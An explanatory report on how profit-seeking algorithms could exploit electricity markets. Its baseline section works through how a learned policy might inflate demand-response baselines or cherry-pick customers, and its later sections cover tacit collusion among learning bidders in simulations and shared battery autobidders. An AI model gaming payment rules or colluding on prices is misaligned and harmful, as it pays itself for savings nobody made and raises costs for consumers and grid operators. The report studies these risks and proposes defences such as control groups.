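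Central control is also risky because one fault can affect every device at once. National Grid ESO's study lists the failure of a charging company's IT system as a possible cause of sudden changes in demand. A faulty update that started 150,000 chargers together would add just over 1 GW of demand. British charge points must remain able to charge when they lose their network connection, so an outage could end the coordination while cars keep charging.

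## Can a profit-seeking algorithm exploit the rules of an electricity market?

A single controller can also do harm if following the wording of a rule earns more than providing the service the rule was meant to secure. Companies and households have exploited payments for cutting electricity use in this way. In Great Britain, storage operators lawfully do something similar behind congested power lines. People devised the schemes on record, and regulators' accounts do not describe a learned policy discovering one in a live market. But a policy trained only to maximise payments could learn them.

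### How to inflate a baseline

Programmes that pay for demand response have to estimate each customer's baseline from past use, which the customer controls.

The standard British baseline method averages a home's use in the same half-hour over the last ten eligible weekdays (Grimwood, 2026, *All about that baseline*). The grid operator, NESO, adopted a version of it for its Demand Flexibility Service, which pays households to use less during announced events. Days with an event do not count towards the average.

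Suppose a home normally uses 1 kWh in the evening window, cuts that to 0.5 kWh during an event, and earns £3 for each kWh saved. Electricity costs 28p per kWh. The home can raise its baseline by using 2 kWh on ten earlier evenings. If it has a battery, it can store the extra 1 kWh and use it later the same night, losing about 10% of the energy.

| | Normal use | Wastes 1 kWh on ten evenings | Stores 1 kWh on ten evenings |
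|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 kWh | 2 kWh | 2 kWh |
| Payment per event | £1.50 | £4.50 | £4.50 |
| Cost of raising the baseline | – | £2.80 | £0.27 |
| Extra profit with one event | – | £0.20 | £2.73 |
| Extra profit with two events | – | £3.20 | £5.73 |

The last row assumes that both events happen before ordinary evenings replace the inflated ones in the average. In every column the home actually saves 0.5 kWh, but the operator pays three times as much once the baseline is inflated. The home has also added 10 kWh to evening demand over the previous two weeks, at the time of day when the grid is usually under most strain.

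Few people would go to this trouble for 20p. A company that controls 100,000 homes with batteries would gain £273,000 from a single event.

Lucy Yu's independent review for the UK government, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (8 September 2026), warns of this scheme. According to Bloomberg's account, as relayed in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英国拉响警报* (2026), the review describes an algorithm that works out when events usually happen, such as 7 pm, and runs heat pumps or charges batteries at that hour on earlier days. The review argues that people already game these markets but AI could do it quickly, continuously and on a large scale, so regulators should act before the problem appears. The news site's headline presents this as already happening, but the passages it quotes describe what AI could do. The review drew on about 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews,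 according to Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Such sources are good for learning what the industry worries about, but they don't measure how often those problems occur.

### Would a learned policy find the scheme?

That depends partly on how far ahead the policy looks. One extra kWh on one evening raises the baseline by 0.1 kWh, which is worth 30p at the next event. If an agent acts every 15 minutes and the event is ten days away, a discount factor of 0.99 makes that 30p worth almost nothing to it. A factor of 0.999, which Hussain and colleagues chose so that their battery would store energy overnight, makes it worth 11p. That is too little to justify wasting 28p of electricity, but four times the 2.7p that a battery loses.

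The agent would also have to detect the effect. A single home's bill varies by far more than 30p for other reasons, but a company with thousands of homes can try different behaviour in different groups and compare the payments.

An optimiser that plans one day at a time would miss the scheme, because the payment comes after the day it is planning for. If its programmer put the baseline formula into the objective and extended the planning horizon to two weeks, the optimiser would find the scheme on the first run, and the programmer would find it hard to claim ignorance.

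Choosing customers can be as profitable as changing their behaviour. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a baseline that is wrong by 0.3 kWh, half of them too high and half too low. If all the homes take part, the errors cancel out. A company that enters only the 500 homes whose baselines are too high is paid for 150 kWh that nobody saved, or £450 per event. An algorithm trained to pick the most profitable customers would do this even without information about how baselines work. Elizabeth Allkins, a consultant who helped to assess the British method, told Grimwood that companies with detailed data could cherry-pick customers in this way.

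### The paper mills in Maine

The clearest documented cases of exploitation are almost twenty years old and involved no AI. In 2007, ISO New England paid large customers for drawing less power from the grid. It measured each customer's baseline over five business days, then updated it with later days, but left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut demand.

Rumford Paper's mill in Maine used about 95 MW and normally generated almost all of it on site. According to the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) from FERC, the US federal energy regulator, the mill cut its own generation by 30 to 40 MW during the five days used to measure its baseline and bought the difference from the grid. It then resumed normal generation and claimed the drop in purchases as a reduction. Every weekday it offered this supposed reduction at close to the lowest price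 allowed, so ISO New England almost always accepted, and the baseline stayed frozen for six months.

FERC's order Lincoln Paper and Tissue (2016) describes how a second Maine mill did the same on a smaller scale. The mill turned its generator down shortly before measurement began at 7 am and back up just after 6 pm.

| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of extra grid power | $120,000 | $10,000 |
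| Received by the mill | $2,836,419 | $379,016 |
| Paid by electricity customers | $3,336,965 | $445,901 |
| Civil penalty | $10 million | $5 million |

Rumford earned about 24 times what the scheme cost, and Lincoln 38 times. Both mills accepted the facts in their settlements without admitting or denying fraud. Both companies went bankrupt, which weakened the penalties. Rumford settled for the $2.84 million it had received plus $200,000.

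A consultancy had proposed the plan to Rumford. FERC assessed penalties of $7.5 million on the consultancy and $1.25 million on its managing member, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). Before enrolling, Rumford's managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultancy assured them that it was. A learned policy does not check whether a plan is legitimate unless its developers build in a review.

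ISO New England ended the scheme in February 2008 by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per MWh, so that it would accept offers less often and the baselines would start to update again. It last accepted an offer from Lincoln on 7 February.

### British households and declared baselines

The first version of Britain's Demand Flexibility Service adjusted each home's baseline for its use earlier on the same day. This made sense because a home that uses more than usual on a cold afternoon will probably also use more in the evening. But Grimwood reports that some customers found they could earn tens or even hundreds of pounds per event by switching on appliances in the hours before it, and shared the method on online forums. If each extra kWh raised the baseline by one kWh, a customer would earn £3 by using an extra 28p of electricity.

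NESO removed the adjustment from later versions of the service. It had also found that the adjustment often hid part of a genuine reduction, because customers who began saving early lowered their own baselines. Without the adjustment, raising the baseline by 1 kWh in the example takes ten evenings and costs £2.80.

Traders in the wholesale market have an easier option, because they may declare baselines calculated by their own methods, although the rules require "good industry practice". Since November 2024, companies in Great Britain have been able to sell reductions in customers' demand without being their supplier. Enel X, which proposed this role for traders, has the impression that most of them declare their own baselines. It gives the example of a car that is plugged in all evening but needs only two hours of charging. With a 7 kW charger, the car's real flexibility is 14 kWh, but a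 trader that claimed to be holding back the charger for twelve hours would report 84 kWh. Enel X has heard people suggest this approach but does not know whether anyone uses it.

Outsiders can rarely check the baselines that traders declare, because customers' meter data are private. An unnamed source told Grimwood that one trader's declared baselines for two weeks in July 2026 were three times its metered consumption. The trader replied that some of its sites have their own generation and storage, which reduce what they draw from the grid. The published totals do not show who is right.

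Traders could also freeze a baseline here, as in Maine. Allkins points out that a trader with a willing buyer could arrange trivial sales on chosen days to exclude those days from the average.

### Selling the same energy again

British storage operators can earn money by repeatedly selling electricity that they do not deliver. Britain has one national wholesale price, but the power lines from Scotland to England are often full when it is windy. When the lines are full, the system operator, NESO, pays to reduce output north of the bottleneck and increase it south of there.

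Suppose the owner of a Scottish battery sells 25 MWh for the next half-hour at £80 per MWh. The lines are full, so NESO tells the owner not to deliver. Because the battery keeps its energy, the owner is willing to pay NESO £75 per MWh for not having to deliver, and keeps £5 per MWh. NESO buys 25 MWh from a gas plant in England at £120 per MWh, for a net cost of £1,125. The owner then sells the same energy for the following half-hour. After six rounds, the owner has made £750 and NESO has spent a net £6,750.

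*Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026), by the British energy regulator Ofgem, explains that this behaviour follows from the market's design and is not prohibited in itself. A licence condition bans excessive profits when NESO turns down output, but it cannot solve the problem, because NESO would still lose £40 per MWh on the replacement power even if the owner paid back the full £80.

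NESO estimates that re-trading added about £99 million to the cost of balancing the grid in 2025/26, up from £64 million the year before. Pumped storage plants, which have been able to re-trade for many years, caused about 80% of the cost over the two years. The monthly cost from batteries rose from £0.09 million in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026. Batteries with contracts to provide fast reserves caused 77% of the battery cost. These contracts require them to keep their charge within a set range, so they may be selling to make room and not just for profit.

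The estimate leaves out how the extra sales affected wholesale prices. The data firm Modo Energy calculates that replacement power cost £180 million between December 2024 and April 2026, but that Scottish batteries still saved consumers about £30 million once the effect on wholesale prices is included.

Some forms of re-trading are illegal. A storage operator must not announce a plan to export that it does not intend to carry out, or move exports into a congested period to profit from being turned down. Suppose a battery could sell at 5 pm for £80 per MWh. It normally has no reason to sell at 3 pm for £70. But if the lines are full at 3 pm, it can sell for £70, pay £65 to be turned down, and still sell at 5 pm, earning an extra £5 per MWh. If the lines have room, it has to deliver at 3 pm and earns £10 less than it would by waiting. The manoeuvre is profitable on average if the chance of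 congestion is above two-thirds.

A policy trained on total profit could learn to sell at 3 pm on windy days without being given any information about power lines. Ofgem evidently has this in mind when it asks companies to ensure that their algorithms do not shift exports towards periods of likely curtailment. It notes that battery operators generally use algorithms for pricing and dispatch, with varying involvement from traders, but does not report any cases of exports being shifted in this way.

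### NESO's plan for storage

NESO's *Storage Behind Constraints* (2026), an August presentation to the industry, calls re-trading "a rational response, not malicious behaviour" and attributes it to the incentives. Of 16 options, NESO prefers changing its own dispatch order as a short-term fix. When a line is full, it would turn down wind and gas plants first and storage last, even if storage is cheaper to turn down.

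In one of NESO's examples, turning down 10 MWh costs £100 from a wind farm and £50 from a battery. Suppose the battery has only 10 MWh left and the congestion lasts six half-hours. The battery keeps its energy when it is turned down and can sell it again, so turning it down in all six half-hours costs £300 in total, plus the replacement power. Turning down the wind farm once instead costs £100, and the battery then runs empty.

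The change would take three to six months. NESO is also comparing permanent alternatives that would take one to two years to introduce. These include a limit of one paid cycle per period of congestion and a market in which storage bids to be available when lines are full. In a response published by Regen, the storage industry's trade body has asked NESO to drop the short-term fix and go straight to a permanent one. Modo Energy estimates that excluding Scottish batteries from the balancing market altogether would cut their £30 million benefit to consumers to about £11 million.

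### Has any learned policy done this?

The documented cases can all be explained without a learning algorithm. A consultant designed the Rumford scheme, and forum users spread the British one. Re-trading involves software, but any scheduler that compares prices would do it, whether or not it learned by trial and error. The closest evidence of learned policies exploiting a market comes from simulations, such as the one in which a virtual power plant's agent learned to raise the market price.

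The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance. If a learned policy did inflate baselines, an outsider would see only that homes used more electricity on some evenings, and the company running it might not know why. Proving it would probably require the company's training records.

### Rules that are harder to exploit

A longer baseline period makes the baseline more expensive to inflate. With twenty days instead of ten, wasting 1 kWh an evening would cost £5.60 and pay off only after two events. But a battery would still lose only 55p, and a four-week average is less accurate when the weather is changing. Limiting how many days in a row an event can exclude from the baseline would prevent it from freezing.

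A control group removes most of the incentive to raise use before an event. For each event, the operator would randomly choose some enrolled homes to receive no request, and measure savings against their use that evening. If those homes use 1 kWh each and the others 0.5 kWh, the saving is 0.5 kWh per home, whatever anyone did in the previous two weeks. Someone other than the trader has to choose the control homes and block the trader's access to them, or its software could raise their use during the event. The method also needs many homes. If use varies by about 0.5 kWh from home to home, comparing 1,000 homes with 500 control homes gives a typical error of about 0.03 kWh in the average saving, but doesn't show what any one household saved.

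Payment by metered schedule removes the need for an estimate. As with a hedge, the home buys a fixed amount of electricity in advance and sells back what it does not use. Using more on earlier evenings then earns nothing, and the home must buy any extra kWh before it can sell it back. A proposal by the British company Flexitricity would move in this direction by making wholesale traders compensate suppliers directly for the electricity the traders sell on, instead of leaving the cost to a fund that all suppliers pay into. But schedules do not stop re-trading, which starts when a battery's operator declares a schedule that the grid cannot accommodate.

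Regulators can also publish what they will not accept. Flexitricity's founder, Alastair Martin, told Grimwood that Ofgem was once reluctant to do this for its rule on congestion payments, because companies would trade up to the limit. He thinks an unpublished limit is worse, because it favours the companies most willing to take risks. Developers could also program a published limit as a test. They could run the same policy in a simulator with and without the event payments, and reject it if the payments make homes use more electricity on ordinary evenings.

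## Do learning bidders raise prices without agreeing to?

In simulations, bidding algorithms that never communicate often produce prices above the competitive level. Some of that increase comes from market power each seller already has, and some from algorithms that stop learning too early. A few experiments also show tacit collusion, but researchers disagree about whether it would persist in a real market.

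### Collusion without an agreement

Suppose two power plants, D and E, can each meet the whole demand of 100 MW at a running cost of €50 per MWh. They bid in whole euros up to a cap of €90, and equal bids split the sales. If both bid €51, each sells 50 MW and makes a profit of €50 an hour. Neither can gain by changing only its own bid, because a higher bid sells nothing and a bid of €50 makes no profit. This situation is called a Nash equilibrium.

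If both bid €90, each earns €2,000. In a single auction, D would gain by bidding €89, since it would sell all 100 MW and earn €3,900. But the auction repeats every hour. Suppose E answers an undercut by bidding €51 in the next hour and then returns to €90. D earns €3,900 and then €50, or €3,950 over two hours, compared with €4,000 for staying at €90. The prospect of punishment keeps the price at the cap, even though D and E have never communicated.

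Economists call any price above the competitive level supra-competitive, but not every such price involves collusion. In the first auction example, generator B can offer all its power at €199 when demand is 75 MW. A already sells everything it has, and C would lose money below €200, so neither has a profitable response. B's high bid is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium of a single auction, and it reflects ordinary market power. Tacit collusion requires a pattern of reward and punishment, like the one that keeps D from undercutting E.

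In B's market, the price is €60 if everyone bids at cost and €199 in the Nash equilibrium. A study that uses cost as its benchmark will therefore find a large markup there even if nobody colludes.

### The pricing experiment of 2020

Much of the concern about learning algorithms comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market for ordinary goods. The programs knew nothing about the market in advance and could not communicate. Prices settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the single-round Nash equilibrium. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own too, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. The effect weakened with more firms but was still substantial with three or four.

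Calvano and colleagues looked for punishment because high prices can also result from bad learning. An earlier study of Q-learning sellers had found that they restricted output even more when they had no memory and placed no value on future profits. Such sellers cannot punish rivals, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

### Four generators on a seven-bus network

Grid congestion can also raise electricity prices. When a line is full, no more cheap power can reach the customers beyond it, and a generator on their side may become indispensable. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to separate this effect from collusion.

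The simulation had four generators of 35 to 42 MW on a network with seven buses (connection points), each with its own price. Learning agents trained in 18 environments, covering every combination of three demand levels, three sets of running costs, and a grid with or without line limits. Demand and costs stayed constant within each environment.

Each agent chose only how steeply its offers rose above cost. With a running cost of €20 per MWh and a slope of 240, for example, it would offer the first twelfth of its capacity at €30 and the last at €250. After each round, it received its own output and profit and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids. The agents trained for 100,000 rounds with the actor-critic method TD3, starting with random bids and experimenting less over time. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou evaluated them on the last 10,000 rounds.

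The agents did not communicate when they bid, but during training the critics could use information from the whole market, which real competitors would not share. This may have made it easier for the agents to coordinate.

Without line limits, prices rose only modestly above the level from bidding at cost. Demand never exceeded 96 MW, and any three of the generators could supply at least 115 MW, so no single generator was indispensable. With line limits, markups were much larger, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. It was impossible to tell from prices alone whether the agents were colluding or each using the market power that the grid gave them.

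### Three tests for collusion

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked three of the 18 environments for closer study, all with line limits. They chose cases where bids were stable and below the maximum, and where at least one agent could have gained in the short run by bidding differently. These were the most suspicious cases, so the results do not show how common collusion would be.

- **Punishment of a deviator.** The researchers forced one agent to make the most profitable bid against its rivals' latest bids. Colluding rivals should lower their own bids, reduce the deviator's profit and later return to high bids.
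- **Removal of memory and foresight.** They trained the agents again with a very short memory and almost no weight on future profit. An agent needs memory to notice a deviation, and foresight to accept a temporary loss for punishing it.
- **Profitability of deviation.** Starting from the learned bids, the agents took turns to make their most profitable bid. If they had been colluding, the first to change should gain at first but later earn less than before.

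| Case | Punishment | Without memory and foresight | Agents deviate in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, costs of €1 to €40 | Rivals lower their bids, then return | Bids stay high, punishment disappears | Short-term gain, then generally lower profits |
| Low demand, costs of €10 to €30 | Two of three rivals lower their bids, then return | Bids stay high, punishment disappears | Short-term gain, then lower profits for all |
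| Medium demand, costs of €1 to €40 | No clear response | Little change | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that both low-demand cases are consistent with tacit collusion, and that the high prices in the medium-demand case come from the grid. In the second low-demand case, one rival hardly reacted to the deviation. They suggest that this rival could leave the punishment to the other two and still benefit when prices recovered.

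The test without memory and foresight is the least convincing. The researchers had expected bids to fall, but bids did not fall systematically. The researchers still count the result as support for collusion because the punishment disappeared, but an agent that cannot remember a deviation cannot punish it, whatever kept its bids high. The persistence of the high bids is more informative. It suggests that market power from the grid supports much of the price increase even in the two cases that look like collusion, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge.

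The test in which agents deviate in turn cannot distinguish collusion from a failure to find the best bids, because agents that had failed in this way would also profit from deviating, and further competition would also lower everyone's profit. The best evidence of collusion is therefore the punishment, which appeared in two cases selected from 18.

### Market shares and price caps

Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020) simulated a much larger market in *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, but did not test for tacit collusion. Their simulation of the British market of 2018 had 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. One company, or a group bidding as one, learned its bids with DDPG, and all the others bid at cost.

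Prices began to rise once the learner controlled about 10 GW, or 11% of total capacity. With a price cap of £600 per MWh, the average price was £70 to £100 for the smaller learners and £170 to £220 for the largest groups. Kell and colleagues put the jump in price at about 35% of capacity, but the location is uncertain because they tested a group of two companies with 23.4 GW and a group of three with 31.8 GW, and nothing in between.

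With the cap lowered to £150, roughly twice the average 2018 price, the average price stayed between £60 and £80 whatever the learner's size. In a further test with the largest group, the average price rose significantly only with caps above £190. Real caps are usually far higher, partly to pay for plants that seldom run.

These results show what a cartel could do, because each group had a single learner and its rivals never responded. They probably also overstate the price increase, because Kell and colleagues rewarded the learner for a high average market price rather than for its own profit. Training therefore did not penalize it when its plants failed to sell.

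### Batteries that trade too little

Storage operators can collude by trading less. Suppose power costs €60 per MWh more in the evening than at midday, and each MWh that batteries move from midday to evening narrows that gap by €2. Two battery owners compete, and their batteries lose no energy. In the Nash equilibrium, each moves 10 MWh, the gap shrinks to €20 and each earns €200. If both moved only 7.5 MWh, the gap would be €30 and each would earn €225. Customers would pay more in the evening, although neither owner had made an unusual bid.

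Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied this kind of market with a few simple learning algorithms that operated batteries. The algorithms saw only past market prices and their own earnings, and they quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attribute this to the algorithms trying too few alternatives (poor exploration). In their simulations, a regulator could bring the outcome closer to what was best for society by requiring decentralised learning or intervening while the algorithms were still learning.

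### Tuning an Italian model until it competes

Companies can also keep prices high by building too few power plants. Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing long-term electricity market design for ambitious decarbonization targets*, trained PPO agents to make investment decisions in a simplified Italian market from 2020 to 2040. The model fixed the agents' daily bids at running cost.

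Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues ran 58 tests of training settings and looked for those that gave competitive outcomes, including total profits that were positive but fairly low. Profits depended heavily on the settings. For example, allowing larger policy updates and using less data for each one raised profits. A company could therefore change how strongly its software competes by adjusting a technical setting with no obvious connection to prices. Because the researchers selected settings for competition, their model cannot show that learning agents compete by default.

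Even after the tuning, investments earned more than the model's 8% annual discount rate. Depending on the market design, average returns ranged from 11.4% to 17.5% with eight companies and from 10.4% to 15.1% with 32. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: cautious strategies, limits on how much each company could build, and weak competition or collusion induced by the learning algorithm. Doubling the building limits for solar power and one type of gas plant lowered returns only slightly.

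### Training time and changing demand

Many of these simulations run far longer than a company could experiment in a real market. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and similar programs in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) needed more than two million on average.

Newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, repeated the 2020 experiment with a version of SAC, which can learn about many similar prices from a single trial. After 50,000 rounds, two firms earned on average about 30% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made.

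| Rounds of training | If prices change hourly | If prices change every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (Frick) | 5.7 years | 174 days |
| 100,000 (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou) | 11.4 years | 347 days |
| 2 million (Eschenbaum and colleagues) | 228 years | 19 years |

The objection is therefore weaker for a five-minute electricity market than for most others. Bidders there also learn the result of each auction almost at once, whereas a shop may wait days to see how customers react to a new price.

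Not all of Frick's high prices were stable. Frick forced one firm to undercut the other for a single round and found that this was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. This share is a poor measure of collusion by itself, because it had been 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little to gain from undercutting. Where undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

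Another method, PPO, raised profits by more than 80% of the monopoly gain in about 5,000 rounds, which would take 17 days in a five-minute market. Firms using PPO charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so a better competitor could have undercut them without being punished.

Real markets change, and a faster algorithm does not solve that problem. In the seven-bus simulations, demand was constant, so prices could fall only if a bidder changed its bid. In a real market, more wind could also lower prices. An agent that sees only prices might mistake that drop for an undercut and start a price war, or overlook a real undercut. Fixed demand also rules out demand response, which would weaken market power.

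Calvano and colleagues found that collusion survived random changes in their market, but a review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), notes that some other results with Q-learning do not survive noise.

### Collusion by mistake

Some apparent collusion is a learning error that happens to be profitable. Suppose D and E may bid only €90 or €75. Each keeps one estimate of the hourly profit from each bid and has no memory of past rounds. If both bid €90, each earns €2,000 an hour, and if both bid €75, each earns €1,250. If one bids €75 and the other €90, the lower bidder earns €2,500 and the higher bidder earns nothing. Each therefore earns more by bidding €75, whatever the other bids.

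If early experiments lead both plants to estimate that bidding €90 earns €2,000 and bidding €75 earns €1,250, both will bid €90. D would have to try €75 again to discover that it now earns €2,500. With a learning rate of 0.1, D would need nine such trials before its estimate for €75 exceeded its estimate for €90. If the programmer has already phased out experiments, D and E will keep bidding €90 indefinitely, even though neither threatens to punish the other for undercutting.

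Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, prove a general version of this result for simple Q-learning programs. Programs that keep experimenting at a constant rate eventually stop cooperating, while programs that stop experimenting too soon may never learn to compete. In simulations, more thorough experimentation also reduced cooperation among Q-learning programs that could remember the previous price.

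More advanced algorithms often compete harder. Abada and colleagues found that the apparent collusion disappeared with actor-critic methods, which also earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, so a company would gain by replacing its simple algorithm. Abada and colleagues argue that if all companies in a market kept using simple algorithms, that might itself be a sign of collusion.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that PPO and deep Q-networks settled closer to the Nash price than ordinary Q-learning. High prices were even less likely when the two competitors used different methods. Frick's results only partly agree with these findings. The SAC agents captured less of the monopoly gain than Eschenbaum and colleagues' Q-learning programs, which reached 70%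 to 87%, but still kept prices above the competitive level.

Calvano and colleagues expected mistaken collusion to be short-lived because companies would drop algorithms that are far from optimal. But the owner of D gets €2,000 an hour instead of €1,250, and so has little reason to drop its algorithm. Customers pay the higher price whether or not the collusion is mistaken. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites this as a reason to look at prices rather than the strategies behind them, but warns against treating every high price as collusion.

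More exploration can correct a learning mistake, but it may not end collusion sustained by punishment. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies simple algorithms that track how profitable each price has been. It found that extra exploration sometimes reduced seemingly collusive outcomes, whereas some earlier work had linked exploration to a higher risk of collusion.

### Unfamiliar rivals and training in simulation

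Companies could avoid years of costly experiments by training their bidders in a simulator before release. But collusion learned with one rival may fail with another, so bidders that collude in the simulator may not collude in the real market.

Eschenbaum and colleagues tested this by training many pairs of Q-learning programs separately and then matching programs from different pairs. The original pairs captured most of the monopoly gain. In the new pairs, prices fell to about the Nash level and did not recover, however long the programs played with fixed strategies.

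This happened because each program had overfitted to the habits of one particular rival. Suppose D has learned to return to a high bid after both plants have bid €51, but its new rival does so only after both have bid €60. A single price cut could then leave both stuck at a low price. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that results also varied greatly when learned algorithms competed with humans, who were unfamiliar rivals and used many different strategies.

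Two changes made collusion more robust. The first was letting the programs keep updating their strategies after meeting the new rival. This restored a fairly high level of collusion, but Eschenbaum and colleagues think it would take too long in practice. The second was letting them see only their own last price. In some settings, especially those with higher costs, they then kept prices just as high with a new rival as with the one they had trained against. A rule that only banned bidding software from looking at rivals' prices could therefore make this kind of high price more durable.

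Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the larger risk may arise before the software enters the market, if competitors design their algorithms in similar ways or buy them from the same supplier. How shared bidding software affects real electricity prices is a separate question.

The same few electricity generators may bid against one another every day for years, so they are also unlikely to remain unfamiliar with one another. Frick leaves open whether an agent that has learned to collude in simulation could, with some further training, collude again with a rival that started untrained.

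## What have deployed bidding algorithms done to prices?

The best evidence on deployed bidding software comes from Australia, where the market operator publishes every battery's bids. Wholesale prices there have fallen as the number of batteries using such software has grown. But Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, finds that batteries with the same software keep evening prices slightly higher than they would be if each battery pursued only its owner's profit. The estimated cost to consumers is small, and the evidence for it is indirect.

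### What an autobidder does

A battery's autobidder forecasts prices, estimates the value of the stored energy, bids based on that value, and revises the bid every few minutes. In Australia's main market, the bidder sets a battery's price levels the day before, with up to ten for discharging and ten for charging. Revisions can only move quantities between these levels, and each must include a reason.

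Suppose a 100 MW battery has an hour's worth of energy left, and its fixed prices include A$100, A$150 and A$200 per MWh. At 5 pm, the software expects a price of A$180 later in the evening. To avoid selling for less before then, it offers the energy at A$200, its lowest price above A$180. Half an hour later, the wind forecast improves and the expected price drops to A$140, so the software moves the 100 MW to A$150. If the price then jumps to A$160 for a few minutes, the battery sells, whereas the old bid would have left it idle.

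Real autobidders offer a battery's energy at several prices. They also bid in the markets for frequency services, which pay plants to help keep the grid at 50 hertz. The owner sets the limits, such as how much wear the warranty allows, which contracts the battery must honour and how much risk to take.

The AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) counts 73 million rebids in 2025, about 139 a minute, up from 5.4 million in 2020. Fluence (2026), which sells batteries and the bidding software Mosaic, defends this growth in a submission to the Australian government. Mosaic can update a battery's available capacity every five minutes for all the remaining intervals, and a sale at 6 pm changes what the battery can offer at 7 pm. The AER accepts that frequent rebidding can make prices more efficient, but it sees a risk of manipulation and collusion and finds so much data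 hard to monitor.

### How much do autobidders learn?

According to Fluence, its Mosaic software uses machine learning to forecast prices, then optimises bids within coded market rules, physical limits and the trader's settings. The software does not learn how to bid by trial and error. Fluence calls reinforcement learning impractical for batteries because it cannot reliably enforce limits such as warranty conditions. Fluence concludes that bidding systems in Australia are "fundamentally different" from the pricing algorithms discussed in the AEMC's staff paper.

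The description is plausible, but it does not settle whether the software can harm competition. A safety layer can keep a learned policy within a battery's limits, so reinforcement learning is less impractical than Fluence suggests. More importantly, software can weaken competition without learning by trial and error. In the simulations of tacit collusion, separate agents learned to respond to one another. A supplier that bids for several competitors could get a similar result with fixed rules, for example by maximising their combined profit. Eschenbaum cites two studies of other markets. In one, pricing software raised margins at competing petrol stations. In the other, a shared algorithm for rental housing took competitors' profits into account.

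Fluence's description also gives little information about its rivals' products. Some autobidders are stand-alone software, some come with a trading desk, and some large owners have built their own.

### Do batteries with the same software bid alike?

Eschenbaum studied 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026 and linked 42 of them to one of 11 software providers, using company filings, owners' statements and known combinations of hardware and software. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 batteries with 2.32 GW and Mosaic ran ten with 2.19 GW, together two-thirds of the capacity linked to a provider. Seven of the 14 Tesla links are only probable, often because they were inferred from the battery's Tesla hardware.

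In July 2025, the market operator began publishing the total charge of each region's batteries every five minutes, and each battery's charge a day later. This reform made it easier to see how scarce stored energy was. The table shows how closely pairs of batteries moved together within a day, before and after the reform. In the table, 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

| Pair of batteries | Timing of rebids | Price level of offers to sell |
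|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.22 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.18 |
| Different software, same region | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.27 → 0.23 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.22 → 0.18 |

After the reform, pairs of batteries with the same software in the same region were much more likely to rebid at the same moments. Their offer prices did not become more alike, but those of all other pairs became less alike.

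Bids can move together without coordination. If a provider forecasts tight supply in the evening, it will raise the bids of all its batteries, even if its software maximises each owner's profit separately. The reform also improved the bids, which were higher when the region's stored energy was scarce and lower when it was plentiful. Before the reform, a simple change to the energy bid would have raised a battery's profit by more than A$1 in 21.7% of the intervals tested, compared with 8.8% afterwards.

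Shared forecasts can still make prices less stable. Suppose ten providers of equal size make independent forecast errors that are typically A$30 each. These errors mostly cancel out, so the average error is typically less than A$10. If one provider bids for everyone, the full A$30 error affects the market.

### A test of whose profit a bid serves

A battery that offers energy above the market price may be saving it for a better hour or holding it back to keep the price up. Eschenbaum's test tries to tell these apart in four steps:

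1. Estimate what the stored energy is worth. A model calculates what each battery could expect to earn later in the day from the energy it holds, using the previous 90 days of market data.
2. Change the bid. For intervals between 4 pm and 10 pm in which a battery had unsold capacity priced just above the market, the test moves 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant capacity down to the price level at which the market cleared.
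3. Clear the market again. An open-source copy of the operator's dispatch program calculates the new price and everyone's sales. On unchanged bids, its typical error is 5 cents per MWh.
4. Compare profits. The test calculates how the change would have affected the battery's owner, and how it would have affected other owners whose batteries use the same software.

Suppose batteries F and G have different owners but the same software, and stored energy is worth A$100 per MWh to both. F sells 20 MW and holds back another 10 MW. G sells 150 MW, and the region uses 6,000 MW. The table shows one five-minute interval.

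| | F holds back 10 MW | F offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | A$130 | A$128 |
| Profit of F | A$50 | A$70 |
| Profit of G | A$375 | A$350 |
| Profit of F and G together | A$425 | A$420 |
| Cost to all buyers | A$65,000 | A$64,000 |

Holding back costs F's owner A$20, so it makes sense only if the software's bids also take into account the A$25 that G would otherwise lose. The test expresses this as a weight on the profits of other owners with the same software. A weight of 0 means the software bids only for F's owner, and a weight of 1 means it counts G's profit as if it were F's. Any weight of at least 0.8 explains the bid.

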